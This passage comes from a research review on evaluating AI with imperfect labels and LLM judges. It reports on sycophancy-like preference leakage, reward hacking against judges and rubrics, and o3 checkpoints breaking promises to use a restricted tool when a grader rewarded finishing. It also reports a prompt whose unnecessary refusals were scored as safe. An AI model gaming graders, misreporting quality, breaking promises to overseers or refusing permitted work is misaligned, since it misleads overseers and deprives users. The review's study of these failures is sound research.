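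Test labels from an instrument with different errors also break the link. Vasquez trained models to assign subjects to records in a US Department of Energy catalogue, using the catalogue's routine labels. For broad subjects, the best F1 score (which combines the share of assigned subjects that are correct with the share of correct subjects found) was about 0.64 against more of the routine labels, but 0.37 against labels that Vasquez had checked by hand for 1,000 records. The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 mentioned earlier was for narrow subjects, where the scoring rules became stricter at the same time, so the broad subjects give the fairer comparison. But one person made all the independent labels, and nobody measured whether a second person would agree, so part of the drop could reflect that person's habits.

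Changing the instrument helps only if the new one makes mistakes on different cases. A second brand of watch also relies on movement and pulse, so it will probably record lying still as sleep too.

Many developers care only about which model is better, and a ranking can still be correct when models share the labels' errors, provided they all share them to the same extent. Suppose the labels are wrong on 10% of cases, and two models trained on them are wrong on 10% and 15%. If each model is wrong together with the labels on 8% of cases, the models score 0.96 and 0.91, and the gap between their scores matches the true gap in accuracy. But an outside model that is wrong on only 5% of cases, independently of the labels, would score 0.86 and rank last despite being the most accurate of the three.

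Statisticians have found the same pattern in medical tests. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors, but not the other's, were closely correlated with the reference's.

Benchmarks written by language models behave similarly. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judges on conversations generated by GPT-5.5, and then on conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.7. After the switch, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first and the other ranks barely moved. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer of flawed test answers changed judges' scores by an average of 17.8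 points, but the order of the judges stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 1.00. A ranking can therefore be sound for most models but wrong for the one related to the labels, which is often the developer's own model.

### Incorporation bias and criterion contamination

Medical researchers call it *incorporation bias* when the result of the test under study helps determine the reference. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study that asks whether a hand X-ray can predict surgery for a broken finger. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper found the same fault in the police studies it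 reviewed, where a field sobriety test served as both the test and the reference for impairment.

A model trained and tested on watch readings has a slightly different problem, because its own output never enters the labels. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe this problem as correlated errors on a shared source. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and flat X-rays often fail to show it. If a dentist labels an X-ray and a model reads the same X-ray, both will miss a lesion that the image does not show. Hiding the model's output from the dentist prevents incorporation bias but does not prevent these shared misses.

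Of the 44 AI studies Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, 33 tested the model against a human reading of the same image, and another did not explain where its labels came from. Only six used an independent reference suited to detecting current disease. One commercial product family was tested both ways. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people who read the same X-rays, and 47.9% against specialists who read three-dimensional scans without knowing the product's results. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies involved different kinds of patients and differed in size, with 60 teeth in the first and 339 in the second.

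Alkhattab and Bokhary also work out what a model would achieve if it simply reproduced its human labels. In a study of cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found 27% of the teeth with disease that tissue samples confirmed. Suppose a model flags 90% of the cases a reader flags and 2% of the rest. Its sensitivity to the disease itself would be

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26,

although the study would report 0.90. This is a scenario, not a correction anyone could apply to a published figure. If the model's errors were independent of the reader's, the reported sensitivity would be too low instead of too high, and labels from the same image cannot show which case applies.

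Psychologists call a similar problem *criterion contamination*, which occurs when the outcome a model predicts comes partly from the same information as the model's input. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people two interviews, one about their life history and one that asked about each symptom of depression. Language models then estimated each person's depression score, which came from the symptom interview. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with the score at 0.90 when it read the symptom interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history.

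The symptom interview's large advantage over the life history disappeared against a separate questionnaire that participants had filled in themselves, where the correlations were 0.53 from the interview and 0.55 from the life history. The interview score correlated with the questionnaire at 0.58, so a model whose output correlated with the interview score at 0.90 should reach about 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52, close to the observed 0.53. The life history did better than the 0.33 that the same calculation predicts, so it may contain signs of depression that the interview score leaves out. The researchers changed the prompt for the questionnaire comparison, which makes this explanation less certain. Nobody had trained these models on the participants' scores, so a shared source can inflate a result even without shared training labels.

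### Sleep advice from Fitbit records

In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one language-model pipeline to produce both the training targets and most of the test, and that pipeline took all its facts from a wearable. They wanted small models that could write sleep advice on a person's own device. Their data were Fitbit records from 1,500 adults in All of Us, a US health research programme, with 14 to 60 consecutive days per person.

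Expert-written advice for so many people would have been expensive, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol in four roles to produce it. One agent summarised the person's record. Another described the main sleep pattern and chose relevant items from 22 "evidence cards", short statements drawn from sleep research and health guidelines. A third wrote the advice. A fourth read the advice, without seeing which cards the second agent had chosen, and worked out which ones it relied on. The pipeline tried each case at most five times and kept it only if the two lists of cards matched exactly.

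The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, on the pipeline's output for 1,200 people and tested them on the other 300. Four of the five test metrics compared a model's advice with the pipeline's advice for the same person. Evidence F1 measured whether the model relied on the same cards, Value F1 measured whether it gave the same numbers, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore measured how similar the text was. For the fifth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rated the advice from 1 to 5.

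| System | Evidence F1 | Value F1 | ROUGE-L | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted alone | 0.288 | 0.404 | 0.251 | 3.48 |
| GPT Health | 0.423 | 0.398 | 0.276 | 3.89 |
| OpenEvidence | 0.424 | 0.261 | 0.213 | 3.79 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the finished advice only | 0.629 | 0.584 | 0.474 | 3.97 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on every step | 0.680 | 0.597 | 0.502 | 4.08 |

GPT-5.6-Sol produced every reference answer when it ran inside the pipeline, but it scored 0.288 when the researchers gave it the same record, all 22 cards and the writing instructions in one prompt. A model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.680. The small model is unlikely to know more about sleep, so its higher score probably comes from having seen 1,200 examples of this pipeline's output, when GPT-5.6-Sol had seen none.

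The researchers' error analysis supports this reading. GPT-5.6-Sol cited an average of 4.7 cards per person, compared with 2.0 in the references. Even if it had included every reference card, its F1 would have been about 2 × 2.0 / (4.7 + 2.0) = 0.60, below the small model's score. It also stated about twice as many numbers as the references did, and 99% of them matched the person's record. When the researchers deleted 30% of the days from each test record, the small model's Evidence F1 was 0.545, higher than any commercial system's score with complete records.

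The pipeline's advice may still be good. Picking a few relevant cards may well be better than citing many, and Tan and colleagues describe a case where it was. For a 69-year-old woman, GPT-5.6-Sol cited five cards and the reference cited three. GPT-5.6-Sol told her to allow more time for sleep, although she already spent about 70 minutes longer in bed than asleep. But the small model would have done just as well on the four comparison metrics if the pipeline had chosen its cards badly, so those metrics cannot show whether it chose well.

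Claude's ratings are better evidence because Claude did not write the references. Claude also rated the small model highest, but only 0.19 points above GPT Health on a five-point scale. Part of that lead may come from the format. One rubric criterion, for instance, was whether each of four sections kept to its assigned role, which the small model had learned from 1,200 examples and the commercial systems knew only from instructions.

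The researchers also collected three rounds of human ratings. In the first, five physicians and medical students rated the four-section structure 4.67 out of 5. In the second, medical students rated 90 pieces of the small model's advice 4.99 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality, but they could not tell whether the advice suited the person because they had no access to the Fitbit records.

The third round provided much stronger evidence. Five raters compared three systems on 30 people, with the names hidden and the records in view. The small model scored 4.47 for overall quality, compared with 3.80 for GPT Health and 3.90 for the larger Qwen model trained only on finished advice. This is good evidence that the small model's advice is better, by the standards of people who did not rely on the pipeline's choices. However, the raters were members of the research team, and GPT-5.6-Sol was not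 included. They also gave so many high scores that Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of their agreement, was only 0.23.

No one compared the Fitbit readings with actual sleep at any stage. The pipeline's automatic checks and the raters who scored "data accuracy" both compared the advice with the Fitbit record. If a Fitbit recorded 59 minutes awake, advice that mentioned 59 minutes counted as accurate, whether or not the reading was correct.

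Some of the advice depends on waking time, which wearables measure poorly. One card treats 20 minutes or less awake after first falling asleep as a sign of good sleep in adults under 65. Labie and colleagues found that the Fitbit Sense detected 96% of sleeping epochs and 51% of waking ones. If the participants' devices had the same error rates, someone who slept for 420 minutes and lay awake for 15 would have a recorded waking time of 0.04 × 420 + 0.51 × 15, or about 24 minutes. This good sleeper would exceed the limit, mostly because the device mistook sleep for waking. Someone who slept as long but lay awake for 60 minutes would have a recorded waking time of about 47 minutes, so the recorded difference between the two people would be 23 minutes instead of 45.

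Tan and colleagues allowed for some device error. One card says that deep and REM sleep estimates may differ from laboratory results and should not become targets. They gave no such warning for waking time, and they instructed the pipeline not to mention how the data had been collected. A reader who learns that they "spent 59 minutes awake" is not told that the figure is an estimate from a wrist device. Recording some participants with both the device and polysomnography, then running the pipeline on each set of measurements, would show how often the advice changes.

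### Preference leakage

Using a judge from another company, as in the sleep study, is a sensible precaution because a judge may favour models trained on its own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge these copies against one another on two sets of questions.

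The leakage score compares two judges at a time. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of the comparisons, while Gemini picks that student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The leakage score is the average of this excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its own student.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the scores were 27.9% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both students (−0.1% and 1.7%). Those two judges could still be biased, because the score measures how far two judges differ. If they shared an unjustified preference for the same style, the score would be zero.

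For Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, leakage declined as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data.

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, for example) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

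The kind of training also mattered. The 23.6% came from students that learned to reproduce a large model's answers. Students that learned only from a large model's preferences between pairs of answers scored 5.2%, and giving a student a few sample answers in its prompt produced no leakage. When the researchers mixed in other training data, leakage rose with the share that came from the judge, and no share was small enough to be safe.

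The judges did not seem to recognise the students' answers they favoured. When asked to identify their own students' writing, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, which is about as good as guessing or worse. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, where style matters less.

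The main experiment had no human labels, so it could not show which judge was mistaken. A smaller test did, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4. The judge's error rate in the student's favour was 17.8 points higher than its error rate against the student. Changing the prompt did not help, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of cases reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

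Later studies disagree about how common such favouritism is, partly because they test different relationships. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight models on medical questions and found that every judge favoured its own answers, even judges whose answers were among the weakest. The size of this self-preference, the most direct form of favouritism, varied widely between judges. Roytburg and colleagues reached a more reassuring result, finding that most apparent self-preference vanished once they allowed for a judge's ordinary mistakes.

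DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested for leakage and did not detect it. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 3,800 scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 5, and had five judges score the models' answers. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. Both models had learned from Claude, so the researchers had no model trained on another source for comparison. They instead used a weaker test, checking whether the judges' scores diverged as the amount of training data grew. The result does not contradict the 2025 experiments, because these judges scored answers one at a time, whereas the 2025 judges chose between pairs. No expert graded the answers, so all five judges could have been wrong in the same way.

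Developers often train small, cheap judges on a large model's verdicts, and *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that such judges may inherit the large model's preference for its own writing. A judge with a different name and developer may therefore still favor the model it grades if it was trained on that model's verdicts.

### Search systems that contain their own judge

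Some systems go further and use the judge as a component. A search engine may have a language model rate each result's relevance and then sort the results by that rating. If the same language model later grades the search engine, no other ordering of those results can score higher. This is incorporation bias in its original sense, because the instrument that defines the right answer also helped produce the answer being tested.

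Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, compares using one instrument for both training and testing to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was a perfect search engine.

Many researchers had warned about this circularity, but *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) noted that few had tested it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) tested it on systems submitted to the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The paper reordered every system's results with UMBRELA, an LLM judge of relevance, and then scored them with both UMBRELA and human labels. The scores from UMBRELA were inflated, while those from human labels were only 0.68 to 0.72 out of 1. UMBRELA's ranking of the best systems also no longer matched the human assessors' ranking.

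Dietz stresses that building a judge into a search system often improves the system. Human assessors found that reordering results with UMBRELA improved several of the TREC systems. But this success undermines the evidence for the judge. Researchers validate a judge by showing that it ranks existing systems much as people do. Developers then build the judge into their next systems, whose errors now overlap with the judge's. The earlier validation covered only systems without that overlap, so it doesn't apply to the new ones, even though the judge's scores look as good as before. Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral, and it gets worse as more developers adopt the judge.

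The usual precautions give limited protection. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the same argument, points out that developers can build into a system any tool that an evaluator can use. They can train against a panel of judges as easily as against one, and judges from different companies have still learned from much of the same text. The paper argues that developers could do this but does not measure how often they do. A judge that a developer has never used, even indirectly, should still catch some errors that one the developer has used would miss.

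Dietz concludes that people must keep judging the current systems in every round of evaluation, because human judgment is the one component developers cannot build into them. However, developers can and do use people's past labels as training data. The protection therefore comes from new human judgments of the systems' latest output, made after developers have finished building.

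## Optimising a model against an unverified judge

When a model trains on a fixed set of labels, the errors are fixed too, and the worst the model can do is copy them. A judge that scores new answers throughout training can also be wrong about answers that did not exist when someone last checked it. Training then searches for high-scoring answers, including wrong ones that the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge assesses 95% of a model's answers correctly but accepts almost any solution that ends by checking its own result. If one answer in a hundred ends that way, the flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy. If a developer then rewards the model for every accepted answer, the model will write more of these endings, until most verdicts depend on the flaw. The same judge is now less accurate because it is assessing a different mix of answers.

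*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the standard early study of this effect. They treated one model's scores as the truth, trained other models to imitate those scores, and then optimised against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the score treated as the truth rose and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and the exploitation of a flawed score *reward hacking*.

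Developers optimise against a judge in two main ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that the model produces more answers like those the judge scored highly. Prompt selection keeps the weights fixed and picks the instructions whose answers score highest.

### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let a be the model's accuracy. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, which here means the share of wrong answers it accepts, and n its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes the correct answers it does not reject and the wrong answers it accepts, so

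pass rate = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overrates the model:

gap = (1 − a)f − a·n.

Since the judge's pass rate f cannot exceed 1, the gap between it and the model's accuracy a is at most 1 − a. A judge can overrate a model that is right 90% of the time by at most 10 percentage points, but one that is right 20% of the time by up to 80. This limit is only arithmetic, so it can't be used to predict how close to it the gap will get during training.

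The pass rate can rise because the model gets more questions right, or because the judge accepts a larger share of its wrong answers. The second can happen even if the judge does not change, because f is an average over the wrong answers that this particular model writes.

### Random and systematic errors in a reward

Whatever decides if an answer earns a reward is often called a *verifier*, and one that makes mistakes is a noisy verifier. As with training labels, random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer with the same probability f and rejects every correct one with the same probability n. Then

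pass rate = f + (1 − n − f)a.

The bracketed term is Youden's J. As long as J is positive, only higher accuracy can raise the average reward. If f is 0.30 and n is 0.10, a correct answer earns on average 0.60 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. Training needs more samples to find an improvement, but it still moves toward higher accuracy.

Suppose the judge accepts all correct answers, 10% of untidy wrong answers and 90% of tidy wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time and writes untidily has a pass rate of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. If it learns to write tidily, its pass rate rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.92, even though it is still right only 20% of the time.

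*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by writing a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term. Bias is dangerous when it differs between answers the model could write. Bias that is equal for every answer is harmless because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, it only shifts the score by a constant.

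An error with no visible pattern can still be systematic in this sense if it recurs, as it did with Yang and colleagues' small judges. Averaging repeated scores of the same answer does not remove the error, and a search can find it.

### An audit with a hidden answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the gap with a "hidden anchor", Zhou's term for an answer key that neither the model nor the judge received. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a program can check exactly.

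The small open model Qwen3-4B was both the model being trained and the judge. In each round of training, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou also made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

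Before training, the judge passed 71.6% of answers to the 1,319 test questions, but only 20.9% were correct. It accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so the formula gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, the pass rate averaged 93.8% and accuracy averaged 20.2% over three runs. The gap grew to about 0.74, close to the limit of 0.79.

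Because the model was judging itself, the judge might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark the new answers to a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% before, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes.

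Another control kept the training method and data but used the answer key to choose the preferred answers. The gap then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. When the judge chose them instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards, not the training method.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Share of wrong answers accepted after training |
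|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

When Zhou let the model reason, the gap was only 0.086. This figure comes from one run on a different test set, GSM-Plus, so the comparison is inexact. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the model gave far fewer of them. When a model is usually right, accepting its wrong answers can't raise its average score much, though its score on the questions it finds hardest could still be badly inflated.

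The extreme result depends on artificially low accuracy and does not occur every time. With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five. A search may fail to find the judge's weak spots.

Optimisation can also find the judge's errors without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept one that the judge accepted. The gap between the judge's verdicts and the results of hidden tests was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.59 with 16. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem, as the next section explains.

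### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring hardly helped, since the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write its own answer first and accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the model's answer was in the prompt both times. The test had only 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer.

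If the judge's own answer does not depend on the one it is judging, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which would limit its false-positive rate to 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the answers it was judging must have influenced its verdicts.

The order of the steps may not explain the whole improvement. Zhou limited the ordinary judge's reply to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in a fixed format, which left little room for calculation. In at least some of the experiments, the judge that solved problems independently had far more room. For a developer who only wants a better judge, it makes little difference which change caused the improvement.

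The remedy also worked as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without access to the model's answer, and across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so this reward prevented inflation but did not make the model better at mathematics.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most medical advice.

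### Judges that reason, and a gold standard that was a model

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended tasks. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they treated the scores given by one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used each judge to train three language models.

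Nearly all the trained models ended up with close to the maximum score from their own judge. The gold-standard score kept rising when the judge reasoned before scoring, but it eventually fell when the judge scored immediately, and using a larger judge only delayed that decline.

The judge that led to worse reward hacking did slightly better on a conventional accuracy check, so the check would not have predicted the result. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately had an agreement of 87.8 with the gold standard (100 is perfect), while a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first had 85.9.

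A small Llama model's gold-standard score rose even though the model had stopped doing what users asked. Its output included text that led judges to rate it highly, and the researchers found this strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they read. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 as judge preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, a score that placed it above Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result alone does not show that the strategy would work on other developers' judges.

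The study's gold standard was itself a model, gpt-oss-120b, so the results show that reasoning judges produce answers gpt-oss-120b rates highly, but can't show that those answers are better for people. The same model also labeled the judges' training data and supplied the reasoning they learned to imitate. Judges that learned to reason without those examples led to ordinary reward hacking, which suggests that the judges trained on the examples had learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its method.

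This also limits a popular way to detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as the warning sign. That test would catch the failures of Liu and colleagues' simpler judges, but it could miss a strategy that fools both judges, since both scores would rise together.

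### Choosing prompts by their scores

Picking the best of many prompts inflates the winner's score even when the judge's errors are random. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true pass rate of 70%, and a developer tests each on its own sample of 100 cases. The best score will be about 79% by chance alone. Retesting the winner on fresh cases will bring its score back to about 70%, but will not remove the judge's systematic errors.

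*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a systematic error in a judge's scoring. An automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt until the judge's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the gain came from words the judge was sensitive to, not from more precise work. The optimiser found those words without being directed towards them. Refining a judge's instructions had limited success. After six rounds of revisions, a code-quality judge matched the experts' labels exactly on 28 of 54 collections of code.

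Some gains remain when a different judge scores the outputs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compared ten prompts from its own search method with ten from a rival method. The original judge, Llama 3.3, gave its prompts an average score of 4.68 and the rival's 4.50, and judges from other model families also favoured the new method. All the judges had reference answers, which make it easier to catch answers that are only plausible. But both sets of prompts had been optimised, so the comparison does not show how much optimisation inflated their scores.

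The judge's strictness can matter too. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts optimised for a strict judge tended to fit particular cases too closely, and those optimised for a lenient judge scored higher when each judge scored the other's prompts. Both judges were models, so lawyers might have ranked the prompts differently.

A judge is safer to use for picking the best of a few finished systems that nobody has tuned to its scores. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges generally agreed with medical specialists on the best tool. They disagreed on the order of the others, with an average correlation of 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

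A judge may also measure only part of what matters. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that told four models to list missing evidence and withhold a diagnosis when they had too little information. The share of answers that the main judge rated unsafe and overconfident fell by 24.6 points, from 49.3% to 24.7%, but a judge from another model family found a drop of only 13.1 points.

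On cases with complete information, where a diagnosis was possible, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and 58 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A team that chose prompts by safety score would have adopted this prompt without noticing the loss, because the score counts an unnecessary refusal as safe.

Three physicians rated a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. By their ratings, the judge caught every unsafe answer but passed only 55% of the safe ones. The 55% figure cannot hold for the whole test, because a judge that flagged every unsafe answer and 45% of safe ones would flag at least 45% of all answers, and this one flagged 24.7% with the new prompt. The safety gain was probably real, since it appeared with both judges, but its size is uncertain.

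### Medical advice that scores higher and gets worse

Many developers now use rubric scores as rewards, adding up the points for each criterion a judge considers met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The judge may credit criteria the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

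In one experiment, researchers trained two models on medical questions, one with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of each judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The model trained with the weak judge also peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test, and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model kept improving.

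The rubrics' flaws remained even with a stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without them, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. No clinicians took part in this comparison, but the panel's preference for the shorter original answers runs against LLM judges' frequent bias towards longer ones.

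Adding up points can itself also do harm, because a model can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one trained model's reply to an emergency did not mention calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. A model, not clinicians, graded the answers on both sets of criteria.

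The researchers could see the incentive before training anything by editing 300 answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Developers can run this kind of test on any judge with few resources.

The researchers recovered about a third of the lost score by grouping the same criteria and giving credit only if every criterion in a group was met. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made no difference. Their full method, which also cancels a group's points for certain serious faults, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. However, the untrained model scored that high partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the rubric's other requirements.

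### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

A model can exploit a judge without representing it, because training has reinforced certain habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the case where a model does represent its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

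Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model seeking reward and a model following the developer give the same answer. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader's rewards conflicted with the developer's wishes. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's stated the reverse. Comparing the copies shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

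They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. One test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it then needed to finish a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
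|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents. The main effect was therefore that it became honest when it learned that honesty would be rewarded. This is welcome, but it may last only as long as the model expects a grader that rewards honesty.

The method passed a reasonable check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained a model to hack rewards, and on a question of coding style this model sided with the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results are for unreleased versions and come mostly from coding tasks, so they do not show how often finished products behave this way. They also do not show that faulty graders cause reward-seeking, which could develop under an accurate grader too.

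If a model seeks reward, replacing a faulty judge may not help for long. A reward-seeking model could adapt to the new judge as soon as it had some information about it, whereas a model with fixed habits has to discover the judge's weaknesses through further training. The reward-seeking model's scores on safety tests would also be less informative, since it would try to satisfy whatever grades those tests.

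### Real gains from training with a judge

Training with a judge can still produce improvements that independent experts recognise. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated medical consultations, with another Gemini model as both judge and source of reward. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and original models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases, and its treatment plans in 75.3%.

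This judge had an important advantage over Zhou's. It received the correct diagnosis and treatment for every simulated patient, so it could check answers against the facts of the case instead of assessing how plausible they looked. The researchers also subtracted points for invented information, dangerous treatment and very long conversations. Without the length penalty, they report, the model fell back on asking about every possible symptom.

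Liévin and colleagues did not rely on the training judge's scores as their main evidence. By that judge's count, the trained model missed warning signs in 31.5% of difficult cases, down from 45.5%. It underestimated urgency about as often as before. All the patients in these tests were simulated, so the benefit to real patients is unknown.

The result may also depend on the subject matter. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same kind of rubric training to writing, two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every comparison, whereas in medicine both preferred the untrained one. No people rated the writing, so this result is much weaker evidence than the clinicians' preferences.

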